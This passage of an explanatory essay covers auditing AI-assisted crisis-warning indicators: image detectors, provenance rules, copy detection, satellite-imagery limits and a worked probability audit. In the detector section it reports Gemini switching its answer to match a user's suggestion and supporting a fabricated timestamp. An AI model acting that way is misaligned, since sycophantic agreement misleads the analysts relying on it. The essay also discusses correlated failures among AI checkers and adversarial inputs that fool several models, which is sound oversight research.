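An AI-generated picture may have no mark because its generator never added one, or because someone removed it. Suppose half the pictures from the border are AI-generated, 60% of these originally had a mark, and a quarter of those marks survived reposting. Then only 15% of the AI-generated pictures still have a mark. If the auditor finds no mark on a picture, the probability that it is AI-generated falls only from 50% to 46%.

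A valid mark is much stronger evidence that AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the picture is false. A malicious user could run a real photograph through an AI editor, change nothing important, and cite the resulting mark as proof of forgery.

Platforms that rely on marks have the same difficulty. X suspends users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI-generated war videos without saying so. But Brookings points out that this policy relies on Community Notes, which rarely reach the public, and on metadata, which people can remove.

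### Marking duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act should make machine-readable marks more common. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 requires them on AI-generated audio, images, video and text, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes of real persons, places or events to disclose it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the act and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, its only change to the timing of Article 50 was to give generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Until then, a new picture from one of these older systems can lawfully have no mark.

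Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The business federation FEDIL says nobody has to label content they published before the rules applied.

The act's exceptions matter for an audit baseline. Publishers don't have to disclose that AI wrote a text if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, according to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software. A newspaper index can therefore count many AI-written articles that carry no visible label. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a propagandist who runs an open-weight model outside Europe can leave out the mark. The law will make missing marks somewhat more informative about ordinary material from large companies, but not about deliberate forgeries.

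### How often are detectors wrong?

For unmarked material, an auditor may use an AI detector, a program trained on examples of human-made and AI-made material to tell the two apart. It gives each new item a score, and the user or developer chooses the score above which an item counts as AI-made. Unlike a watermark detector, it looks for traces that nobody added on purpose.

NewsGuard tested five image detectors in April and May 2026. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, used 15 authentic pictures connected with the Iran war. They also made two AI-edited versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and another with a changed meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship. The detectors labelled these shares as AI-generated:

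| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(For Hive's last result, the article gives a count of nine out of 15 but a percentage that corresponds to eleven.)

The two detectors that never rejected an authentic picture also missed the most serious manipulations. Their perfect record on authentic pictures is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly rejects 18% of such pictures would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 15. The detectors gave conflicting verdicts on 35 of the 45 pictures.

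A positive result is less convincing when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10% of an analyst's pictures have a changed meaning and the rest are authentic. If ZeroGPT performed as it did in the test, only about 34% of the pictures it flagged would be fakes. An analyst who discarded every flagged picture would lose almost two authentic ones for each fake removed.

ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can cause false alarms, and that news pictures from war zones often have the blur and high contrast that make his detector less reliable. The Reuters Institute says compression can also hide signs of manipulation. An auditor therefore can't assume that compression always skews the result in the same direction.

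Text detectors can have much lower false-alarm rates. In the American newspaper survey, Pangram flagged only 0.1% of opinion articles from before ChatGPT, though machine translation lowered its scores. Paraphrasing can weaken detection more. In a 2023 experiment by Krishna and colleagues, paraphrasing AI-written texts cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Newer detectors may do better, but an auditor would have to test them on paraphrased and translated crisis reports.

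Chatbots are a poor substitute for a detector. The Reuters Institute's article reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine. Gemini also correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, but changed its answer to Los Angeles when the user suggested it.

### How people used detection to dismiss authentic pictures

During the 2026 war with Iran, people also used detectors, or pictures that looked like a detector's output, to reject real evidence. The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user then posted coloured "heatmaps" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence that AI had probably generated the photographs. Specialists who examined the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani doubted that a real forensic test had produced them, and one thought AI had.

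Kouchari posted his original photographs next to the edited ones, which showed the same people in the same positions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken pictures of the scene seconds later from another position. His pictures were better evidence than another detector's result, because they came from a different camera at the event. However, the French agency Abaca distributed both men's pictures, and it had also distributed SalamPix's fakes. Distribution by a well-known agency therefore doesn't show whether a picture is authentic, even if that agency has distributed fakes before.

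An X account claimed, in posts with more than 600,000 views, that a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran was fabricated. The account had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture, so the results were not useful for judging the original file. Users also cited a 96.9% score from Hive to claim that a real video of Israel's prime minister in a café was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit affected the score.

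Analysts who share a detector may all discard the same authentic footage, so the auditor should record which detector each analyst used and what it rejected, and keep the rejected items for a person to examine.

### Following a claim back to its root source

None of these tests shows where a claim began. A human-written article can be based on an AI-generated video, and ten AI-written articles can describe ten separate interviews. To find the root source, the auditor starts with the reports in the baseline and works backwards.

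The auditor first records what each report cites. In the river incident, the national newspapers cite the translated feed, the feed cites a local news site, and the site embeds a video from social media. The think tank cites two newspapers, so its report is part of the same citation chain.

American intelligence agencies already have rules for recording such links. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires a citation whenever part of an analysis depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original source that analysts can use. Analysts must also describe a source's quality, including possible deception or bias. The directive strongly encourages them to summarize which sources are "meaningfully corroborative". Such a summary for the reports on the Niger documents could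 have shown readers how much of the reporting depended on one foreign service's account.

In a crisis, agencies can publish first and add missing sourcing information within 30 days. That may be reasonable for an urgent warning, but an auditor may have to judge it long before then. ICD 206 also requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources, such as internet posts, for at least a year. Without that record, the auditor may be unable to check the original if the local site has deleted the video or rewritten its article.

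Officials signed the current version of ICS 206-01, a supplement on open sources, on 2 December 2024, and it applies to AI-powered services as well as public and commercial data, Federal News Network reports. According to Pangea Research, it treats an AI tool as a source, so analysts have to describe the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution. The model version, prompt and settings can all affect the result. If a data company supplies information it did not create, the citation should also identify the original owner and any later changes to the information. The existence of these rules does not establish how often agencies follow them.

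When citations are missing, timestamps can rule out some of the ways information could have spread. An article from Tuesday morning can't have copied one that first appeared that afternoon, though both may have copied something older. The earliest copy an investigator finds isn't necessarily the first, and people can falsify dates. In one of the Reuters Institute's tests, Gemini used shadows and street activity to support a fabricated October 2025 timestamp on a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July.

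The auditor then looks for unusual errors and omissions that several reports share. If the translated feed and a supposedly separate OSINT report give the same wrong name for Varn's commander, one may have copied the other. Finally, the auditor merges reports that descend from the same original source, so the newspaper articles, the think tank's report and the event record count as one source for the claim that shots were fired.

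An auditor can also merge too much. A reporter who watched the false video but also interviewed a guard has two root sources, and the interview may contain new evidence. The auditor should therefore merge individual claims instead of whole reports. Two accounts may also resemble each other because both are correct.

### What shared errors reveal about copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a method for detecting copying between sources. It treats a shared false value as stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Two reporters working independently will often give the same correct date, but they are less likely to give the same wrong date because there are many ways to get it wrong.

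Suppose two reports each give five details of the river incident. An independent reporter gets each detail wrong 20% of the time and is equally likely to choose any of ten wrong values. A copyist takes each detail from the other report with probability 80%, and otherwise works independently. The possible results for one detail are:

| Result | Probability if independent | Probability if one copied | Likelihood ratio for copying |
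|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance of copying. If all five details match and are correct, that rises only to 38%. If all five match but two are wrong, it rises to 99.9%. The auditor can't tell who copied whom from this simple calculation, and still needs timestamps or citations.

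The method depends on identifying which values are false. Dong and colleagues estimate this from the data, then revise their estimates of accuracy and copying in turn. But in the first hours of a crisis, nearly every available report may contain the same falsehood, and the method could classify it as true. Evidence from outside those reports, such as the border guards' log, would help to prevent this.

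AI readers may make the same mistake without copying each other. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If two AI-written reports in the example behave this way, a shared false value has a likelihood ratio of about 7 instead of 40, and two such errors put the probability of copying at 95%. If the models also tend to fail on the same details, so that both are wrong 12% of the time instead of 4%, the ratio falls to 2.4, and two shared errors put the probability at about 65%.

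So the method still finds reports that share errors, but it becomes less reliable for determining why they share them. Whatever the reason, the auditor should not count the two reports as independent evidence, but the remedy depends on the reason. If one report copied the other, the auditor needs a different source. If both used a model that misread the same document, a person may be able to correct the error by rereading the document.

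Shared strange errors don't always prove copying, either. In Bradley's test, one model repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so two analysts could get the same invented detail from separate conversations with a model. The auditor could give the original document to the suspected model several times. If the model often produces the invented detail, it is more plausible that both analysts used it to read the document.

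### Two calculations with the same wrong definitions

A complete record of sources can still miss a shared error in how people or programs interpret them. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes such a failure in a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in space, CelesTrak and GCAT. The program calculated seven results in two ways, once directly from the catalogue files and once from a database built from them, and would have reported an error if any pair had differed.

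All seven pairs agreed, but three of the results were wrong. The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue apparently listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both calculations gave 932, but Rovai's latest figure is 220.

The two calculations used different programming methods but imported the same list of GCAT's status codes. If a code was not listed as meaning "gone", the program classed the object as still in orbit. However, a GCAT code describes the event that ended one phase of a flight. For example, GCAT ends its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft at its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its later landing. The program treated the two records as contradictory, although both were correct.

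Another check had counted the same entries in the same database, so it would have repeated any mistake in them. It had seemed to support the results because its total of 3,564 problems exactly matched the sum of six of the seven counts.

Rovai discovered the error when re-examining the data, partly by reading GCAT's definitions. The correction reduced the count to 261, but this was also wrong because it treated every object that had exploded or collided as destroyed. Under GCAT's definitions, such objects can have later phases, which were in a file that the program had never read. Reading the definitions line by line led to this file and to a count of 220. Three automatic checks that Rovai had built after finding the first error did not flag the second. One displayed the suspicious cases, but Rovai took them for confirmation.

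People wrote the original program, so AI did not cause its errors. In September 2026 Rovai tested whether AI models would have written a better check. Three Claude models wrote 75 programs to recalculate the faulty result of 932, and 72 of them produced the same number. Asking for an "independent" calculation or forbidding shared code made almost no difference. Thirty of the prompts included GCAT's definitions, but 29 of the resulting programs still produced 932. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the problem, because it stopped and listed the unclassified codes.

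The experiment covers one task and models from one developer, and the models could not look up the missing file, so it can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere. But tension indicators could fail in the same way. Two research groups might write separate event-coding programs but use the same codebook, which classifies every military exercise near a border as a mobilisation. Both programs would then make the same mistake, even if each applied the codebook perfectly. The auditor therefore needs to record shared definitions as well as shared documents, and check those definitions against what the original sources mean.

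### Why a shared reader is harder to find

Suppose one analyst in Ostrel reads the border guards' log and another examines an image supplied directly by a satellite company. Both the log and the image are authentic, and they have separate root sources. If both analysts ask the same AI model what the evidence means, and the model mistakes a routine patrol for preparation for war, a map of the documents' origins would still show two independent sources.

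The auditor can find this connection only if the map also includes the model. He and Yu reconstruct dependencies from provenance logs and attestations, but they count only the faults chosen for the analysis. In one of their examples, three reviewers use the same model with separate evidence, and the structural cut is 2. He and Yu explain that this figure offers no assurance against a fault in the model itself, because the calculation excluded such faults. Including a fault that could mislead all three reviewers would lower the cut to 1.

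C2PA records don't usually solve this problem. They can identify the AI tool that made or edited a picture, but not the model an analyst later used to interpret it. ICS 206-01 comes closer because it covers AI tools used in analysis, but a citation has to identify the model as well as the product. A sample citation from Babel Street, a software company, names a fictional platform called TalkXYZ and gives the prompt. If a citation for a real platform gave only those details, an auditor could not tell whether the platform used the same model as another agency's product.

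The record also has to cover informal use of AI. An analyst who asks a chatbot one question and paraphrases the answer may leave no citation or watermark, and a text detector would probably classify the report as human-written.

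## How can an auditor rebuild and test an independent baseline?

Tracing claims can reveal that several indicators depend on one video, but the auditor still needs evidence to replace them. That evidence must not have passed through published text, and the auditor then has to test whether it is as independent as it looks.

### Channels that bypass the news

An auditor who orders a satellite image chooses the place and time, and receives the file from the company that operates the satellite. A doctored picture on social media, like the one Tehran Times posted of an American radar, can't enter the baseline this way. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Seismometers record large explosions, but not rifle fire or a column of trucks. Inspectors can look inside a depot if the other government lets them in.

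Ostrel's officers can also telephone their counterparts in Varn and ask what Varn's patrol did. The answer may be a lie, and the auditor should ask whether it comes from the patrol's own report or from the news. Sometimes there is no answer. In February 2022, Ukraine used a European agreement on military transparency to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up, and Russia didn't respond.

These channels all cover less than a newspaper index. An image of a barracks does not help detect a cyberattack, for example. An auditor who orders images only after a warning may also mistake ordinary activity, such as the vehicles always present at a barracks, for preparation. Images of the same sites taken on a fixed schedule, starting in a quiet period, show what is normal there.

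### Two physical means of detection

American missile warning is a useful model for choosing channels. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars detect the missile in flight. Officers look for confirmation from both kinds of sensor before they treat an attack as certain, a practice called dual phenomenology.

The rule works because whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor rarely causes one in the other. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the warning system classified as missiles. An infrared satellite would not have detected those echoes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American launches after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds, which a radar would not have picked up.

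If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. But if both feed a display that wrongly shows them detecting an attack on one day in 10,000, apparent false alarms from both become about a hundred times more frequent. Something similar happened on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Test data got into the live warning system, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the sensor sites and learned that they had detected nothing. An auditor likewise needs access to each channel's data from before a dashboard or an AI summary combined them.

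Confirmation also takes time. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, had to decide whether a satellite alarm was real before ground radars could have detected any missiles. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later detected none.

The rule can confirm that a missile is in the air, but sensors can't detect intentions. In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. An auditor who wants to know whether Varn *plans* to attack can therefore use physical channels only to check for preparations.

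### How satellite imagery became scarce in 2026

Outsiders can lose access to a physical channel just when they need it. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, the California satellite company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. It then extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. A spokesperson said the decision was Planet's own and no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, another large American provider, limited who could order new images or buy old ones, and also denied acting on anyone's orders.

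On 4 April Planet went further, telling customers that the US government "has requested all satellite imagery providers voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" of images of the conflict area, according to a statement printed in The Jerusalem Post. The policy applied to images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected to keep it until the war ended. The Wire (2026) reports that the company would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The Pentagon declined to comment on whether it had made such a request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

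The effect depended on who wanted the images. Alta Grove (2026) reports that Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June that "all our core customers" still had immediate access. A government auditor might be among them, but a newspaper or university has less reason to expect such access. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that reporters had used this kind of image to conclude that an American missile probably hit the school in Minab.

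In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, but the restoration was probably partial or temporary. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes limits in November that covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) describes them as still in place on 2 December.

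Free data from Europe's Sentinel satellites are an imperfect substitute. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) reports that in July the European Union decided, at the request of the United States, to delay the data for part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The open-source investigators Bellingcat later found similar delays, going back to March, over Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed restrictions in November but not which territories they covered. The sharpest Sentinel-2 images also have a resolution of only ten metres, so the auditor could see a burnt-out depot but would struggle to identify a truck.

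Washington's stated reason was that Iran could use the images to target American forces, which is a serious concern. But Abdel-Ghani, relaying the New York Times, reports that early images had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The US government is both the companies' main client and a party to the war. If it asks them to withhold images, an auditor checking one of the government's AI advisors does not have a fully independent channel. An OSINT group, a newspaper and a think tank may also miss the same evidence because they lack the same images, which is a shared error but not contamination.

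The auditor should record a missing image as "no image", never as "nothing unusual". Another country might sell the auditor the missing images. NEWSru.co.il cites Kevin O'Connell, a space-commerce specialist, who thinks China could easily supply images of the same areas, but the auditor would then depend on a different government with its own interests.

When a government has its own satellites, secrecy may also prevent the auditor from explaining to analysts why the audit's finding differs from theirs, because it relies on an image they can't see. Outsiders then have to trust the result, as they still do with Britain's evidence on Niger.

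If one AI model counts vehicles in the images for both the auditor and the AI advisor, the two counts are not independent. Using a second model may not be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others with a similar structure. A camouflage pattern might likewise fool several image-reading models, so a person should look at the original images whenever the finding depends on them.

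### How to test for dependence

Ghanem writes about software security, where similar AI models may write a program, defend it and search it for flaws. Ghanem argues for measuring independence for each pair of systems, because even models from different companies may share training data or search tools.

The article proposes a "coincident-failure ratio", which an auditor can adapt. Suppose the auditor collects 100 harmless incidents that the advisor wrongly called dangerous and 100 equally difficult ones that people wrongly called dangerous, then gives all 200 to the AI reader behind a tension indicator. If it wrongly calls 60 of the advisor's incidents dangerous but only 20 of the others, the ratio is 60/20 = 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The auditor has to match the two sets carefully, because the ratio would be too high if the advisor's incidents were harder. Ghanem also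 recommends measuring again whenever a model changes.

Using different readers can still help when they aren't fully independent. Ghanem describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs often failed together, but a majority vote among three reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. Both studies are preprints.

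The auditor can score the same set of articles with a keyword counter, human coders and models from unrelated families. If only the models show a rise in tension, they probably share a misreading. If all three methods show it, the articles do report more danger, but they could all be based on the same false story.

Every scorer needs the same passages, because a difference in input can look like a difference in judgement. When Iacoviello and Tong gave GPT-4o-mini complete articles instead of the first 2,000 characters, the average score rose from 0.129 to 0.153. The auditor also has to know how the methods normally differ. On the same three newspapers, the keyword index peaked at 1,200 and AI-GPR at 718, so a much higher keyword reading on one day of high tension doesn't mean that either index is faulty.

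The comparison with human coders should cover a quiet month as well as the crisis, because the existing human check of AI-GPR includes few articles from any one period of the six decades it covers. Suppose the coders score 200 articles from each period, and the model's score exceeds theirs by an average of 0.03 in the quiet month and 0.12 in the crisis. If the differences for single articles have a standard deviation of 0.2, the increase of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Iacoviello and Tong mention a method by Carlson and Dell that uses human labels of this kind to correct a biased index. The method can detect a changing bias only if there are enough labels from every period.

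Coders should give their scores before they see the model's. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the model's answer first is no longer independent of it, and cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to give their own answer before seeing it.

The auditor can test whether indicators depend on one item, such as the video, by recalculating them without it or anything derived from it. Any indicator that falls depended on that item. The drop doesn't show that the item was false, since removing a true report would have the same effect. The test can also miss a dependence if two feeds carry the same claim, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The auditor therefore has to remove feeds in groups as well as one at a time.

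In a closed copy of the pipeline, the auditor can insert marked test items, such as an invented clash at a bridge that doesn't exist, and see which indicators record them. The auditor can also add two versions of a real report, one with "confrontation" and one with "exchange of fire", to find out which readers react to the wording. Ghanem suggests planting some test items in public sources to find out which models learn from the same data. For tension indicators, that would mean planting false reports where a rival government might see them. A closed copy avoids this risk, but the auditor can't use it to learn how a claim would spread through foreign newspapers or ministers, because it includes neither.

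**Compare channels before averaging them.** The curves of two indicators can't separate real tension from shared error, but adding a third channel with separate errors makes this possible. Suppose two newspaper indices read *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a score based on ordered imagery reads *Z* = *S* + *e*₃, where *S* is true tension and *e*₃ is unrelated to *S* or the newspapers' errors. Then Cov(*X*₁, *Z*) = Var(*S*), and

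Cov(*e*₁, *e*₂) = Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) − Cov(*X*₁, *Z*).

If the two newspaper indices have a covariance of 150 with each other and the first has a covariance of 100 with the imagery score, 50 of the 150 comes from shared error. This holds only if all three measures use the same scale and track the same kind of tension, which is a strong assumption when comparing newspapers with photographs of barracks. The estimate also needs a long run of data and, like the effective number of sources, can miss a rare shared failure.

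### A worked audit

Suppose that a year after the crisis at the river ends, Ostrel's AI advisor warns that Varn will attack within days. Six of the seven baseline indicators are high.

An unsigned video from an unknown account seems to show a drone hitting a fuel depot in Varn. An event dataset has recorded the strike, an OSINT digest has mapped it, and an analyst's report cites the digest. Varn's foreign ministry has cited the video and promised "consequences". Ostrel's army denies launching a drone, but a volunteer group could have launched one.

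The two newspaper indices are high for another reason. Their newspapers didn't mention the video but did cover an exercise Varn had announced months earlier. Both indices use the same AI model to score articles.

When the auditor removes the video from a closed copy of the pipeline, the event data and the digest return to normal. The analyst rereads the remaining evidence and withdraws the report's conclusion. The newspaper indices don't change, so something else must be affecting them. A review by human coders and a keyword count then show nothing unusual in the same articles, and a test article about a routine exercise raises both indices.

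The auditor has also ordered a satellite image. It shows no unusual movement at Varn's barracks, but cloud covers half the depot.

| Indicator | Reading | What it depends on | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data | High | The video | Counts it with the video |
| OSINT digest | High | The video | Counts it with the video |
| Analyst's report | High | The digest, and so the video | Counts it with the video |
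| Varn's statement | High | The video | Ignores it as evidence of the strike, keeps it as evidence of Varn's mood |
| First newspaper index | High | The shared AI reader | Replaces the score with the human coders' |
| Second newspaper index | High | The shared AI reader | Replaces the score with the human coders' |
| Ordered imagery | Normal | A separate sensor, which a person examined | Keeps it, and notes the cloud |

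The six alarms rest on two shared causes. In the earlier example, danger has a 5% chance beforehand, and each indicator reads high with probability 0.8 if danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. With those probabilities, six independent high readings and one normal one would raise the chance of danger to 99.97%. If each shared cause counts as only one high reading, and the normal reading still counts, the chance is about 43%.

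The tests justify lowering the estimate further. The newspaper alarms came from a misreading, so the auditor gives them no weight. Ordinary coverage could count slightly against danger, but the auditor leaves it out because the exercise had been public for months. The video is still some evidence of danger, because it may be real and because a government planning an attack might fake a pretext. If such a video is twice as likely to appear when danger is real, it doubles the odds. The normal image multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Together, the video and image give a probability of about 2%.

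Varn's statement adds nothing to the evidence for the drone strike, because the ministry relied on the same video as everyone else. But the statement is also a public threat against Ostrel, which makes it evidence that an attack may be coming. Varn's government may believe the video, or may want its own citizens to think it does. If governments make such threats three times as often before an attack as at other times, the probability of an attack rises to about 7%.

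That is close to the 5% the auditor started with, so the auditor should find the warning *unsupported*. Calling it false would mean claiming that Varn won't attack, and the auditor has no evidence for that. Varn could have hidden its preparations, and the auditor can't tell through the cloud whether the depot burned. If the image had only a 40% chance of revealing real preparations, the same calculation would give about 17%. Even if the video were proven fake, the warning could still be true, because an angry government can attack over something that never happened.

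The auditor's finding could read: "We found no reliable evidence of an imminent attack. Four alarms depend on one unverified video, and two others depend on an AI model's misreading of a planned exercise. Varn's government is angry or wants to appear angry. Its barracks looked normal on Wednesday, and we will check them again on Friday."

### When an auditor discounts too much

An auditor who has found many shared errors may start to assume them where none exist. In the earlier example, two independent high readings would raise the chance of danger from 5% to 77%. If the auditor wrongly treats them as one reading, the estimate is only 30%, and ministers may ignore a real threat. An adversary could encourage this mistake by planting an obvious fake among reports of a real troop movement, hoping the auditor will dismiss them all.

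An auditor who is unsure whether two indicators are independent can average over both possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that they are independent or are copies of one reading. The probability that both read high is then 0.72 if danger is real (the average of 0.64 and 0.8) and 0.055 if it isn't (the average of 0.01 and 0.1). When both do read high, the chance of danger is about 41%, which is a fairer summary than the 30% obtained by treating them as copies or the 77% obtained by treating them as independent.

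Israel made both kinds of error in 1973. In the spring it raised its readiness, at considerable expense, for an attack that didn't come. In early October aerial photographs showed an unusually large Egyptian force along the Suez Canal, but Israeli military intelligence took the build-up for an exercise and still thought war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The photographs were accurate and came from Israel's own aircraft, so a better physical channel would not have prevented the mistake.

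How much evidence ministers should require depends on what they intend to do. Let *k* be the harm that a measure causes if no attack is coming, and *B* the harm it prevents, after its own costs, if one is. The measure is worth taking when the probability of attack *p* satisfies

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*k*, or *p* > *k*/(*k* + *B*).

Suppose that taking another satellite image and calling Varn would have a downside of 1 unit and prevent 50 units of harm. Both are worthwhile above a probability of about 2%. Cancelling leave for the border guards has a downside of 5 and prevents 100, so its threshold is about 5%. Full mobilisation has a downside of 100, partly because it could frighten Varn into attacking first, and prevents 400, so its threshold is 20%.

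At 7%, even though the advisor's warning is unsupported, Ostrel should therefore call Varn, order another image and cancel leave, but it should not mobilise. At 17% the choice would be the same, but one more piece of independent evidence could change it. An auditor who reported only that the warning had failed the audit might have persuaded ministers to do nothing.

How serious these consequences are is a political judgement, and an auditor shouldn't make it alone. Ministers could agree on thresholds for each measure in a quiet period, before an alarming video or a confident advisor can influence them. The auditor would then report a range of probabilities, such as 7% to 17%, and say which assumption accounts for the difference. In this case, the assumption is how well Varn could hide its preparations, so the next image should cover the places where it would most likely hide them.
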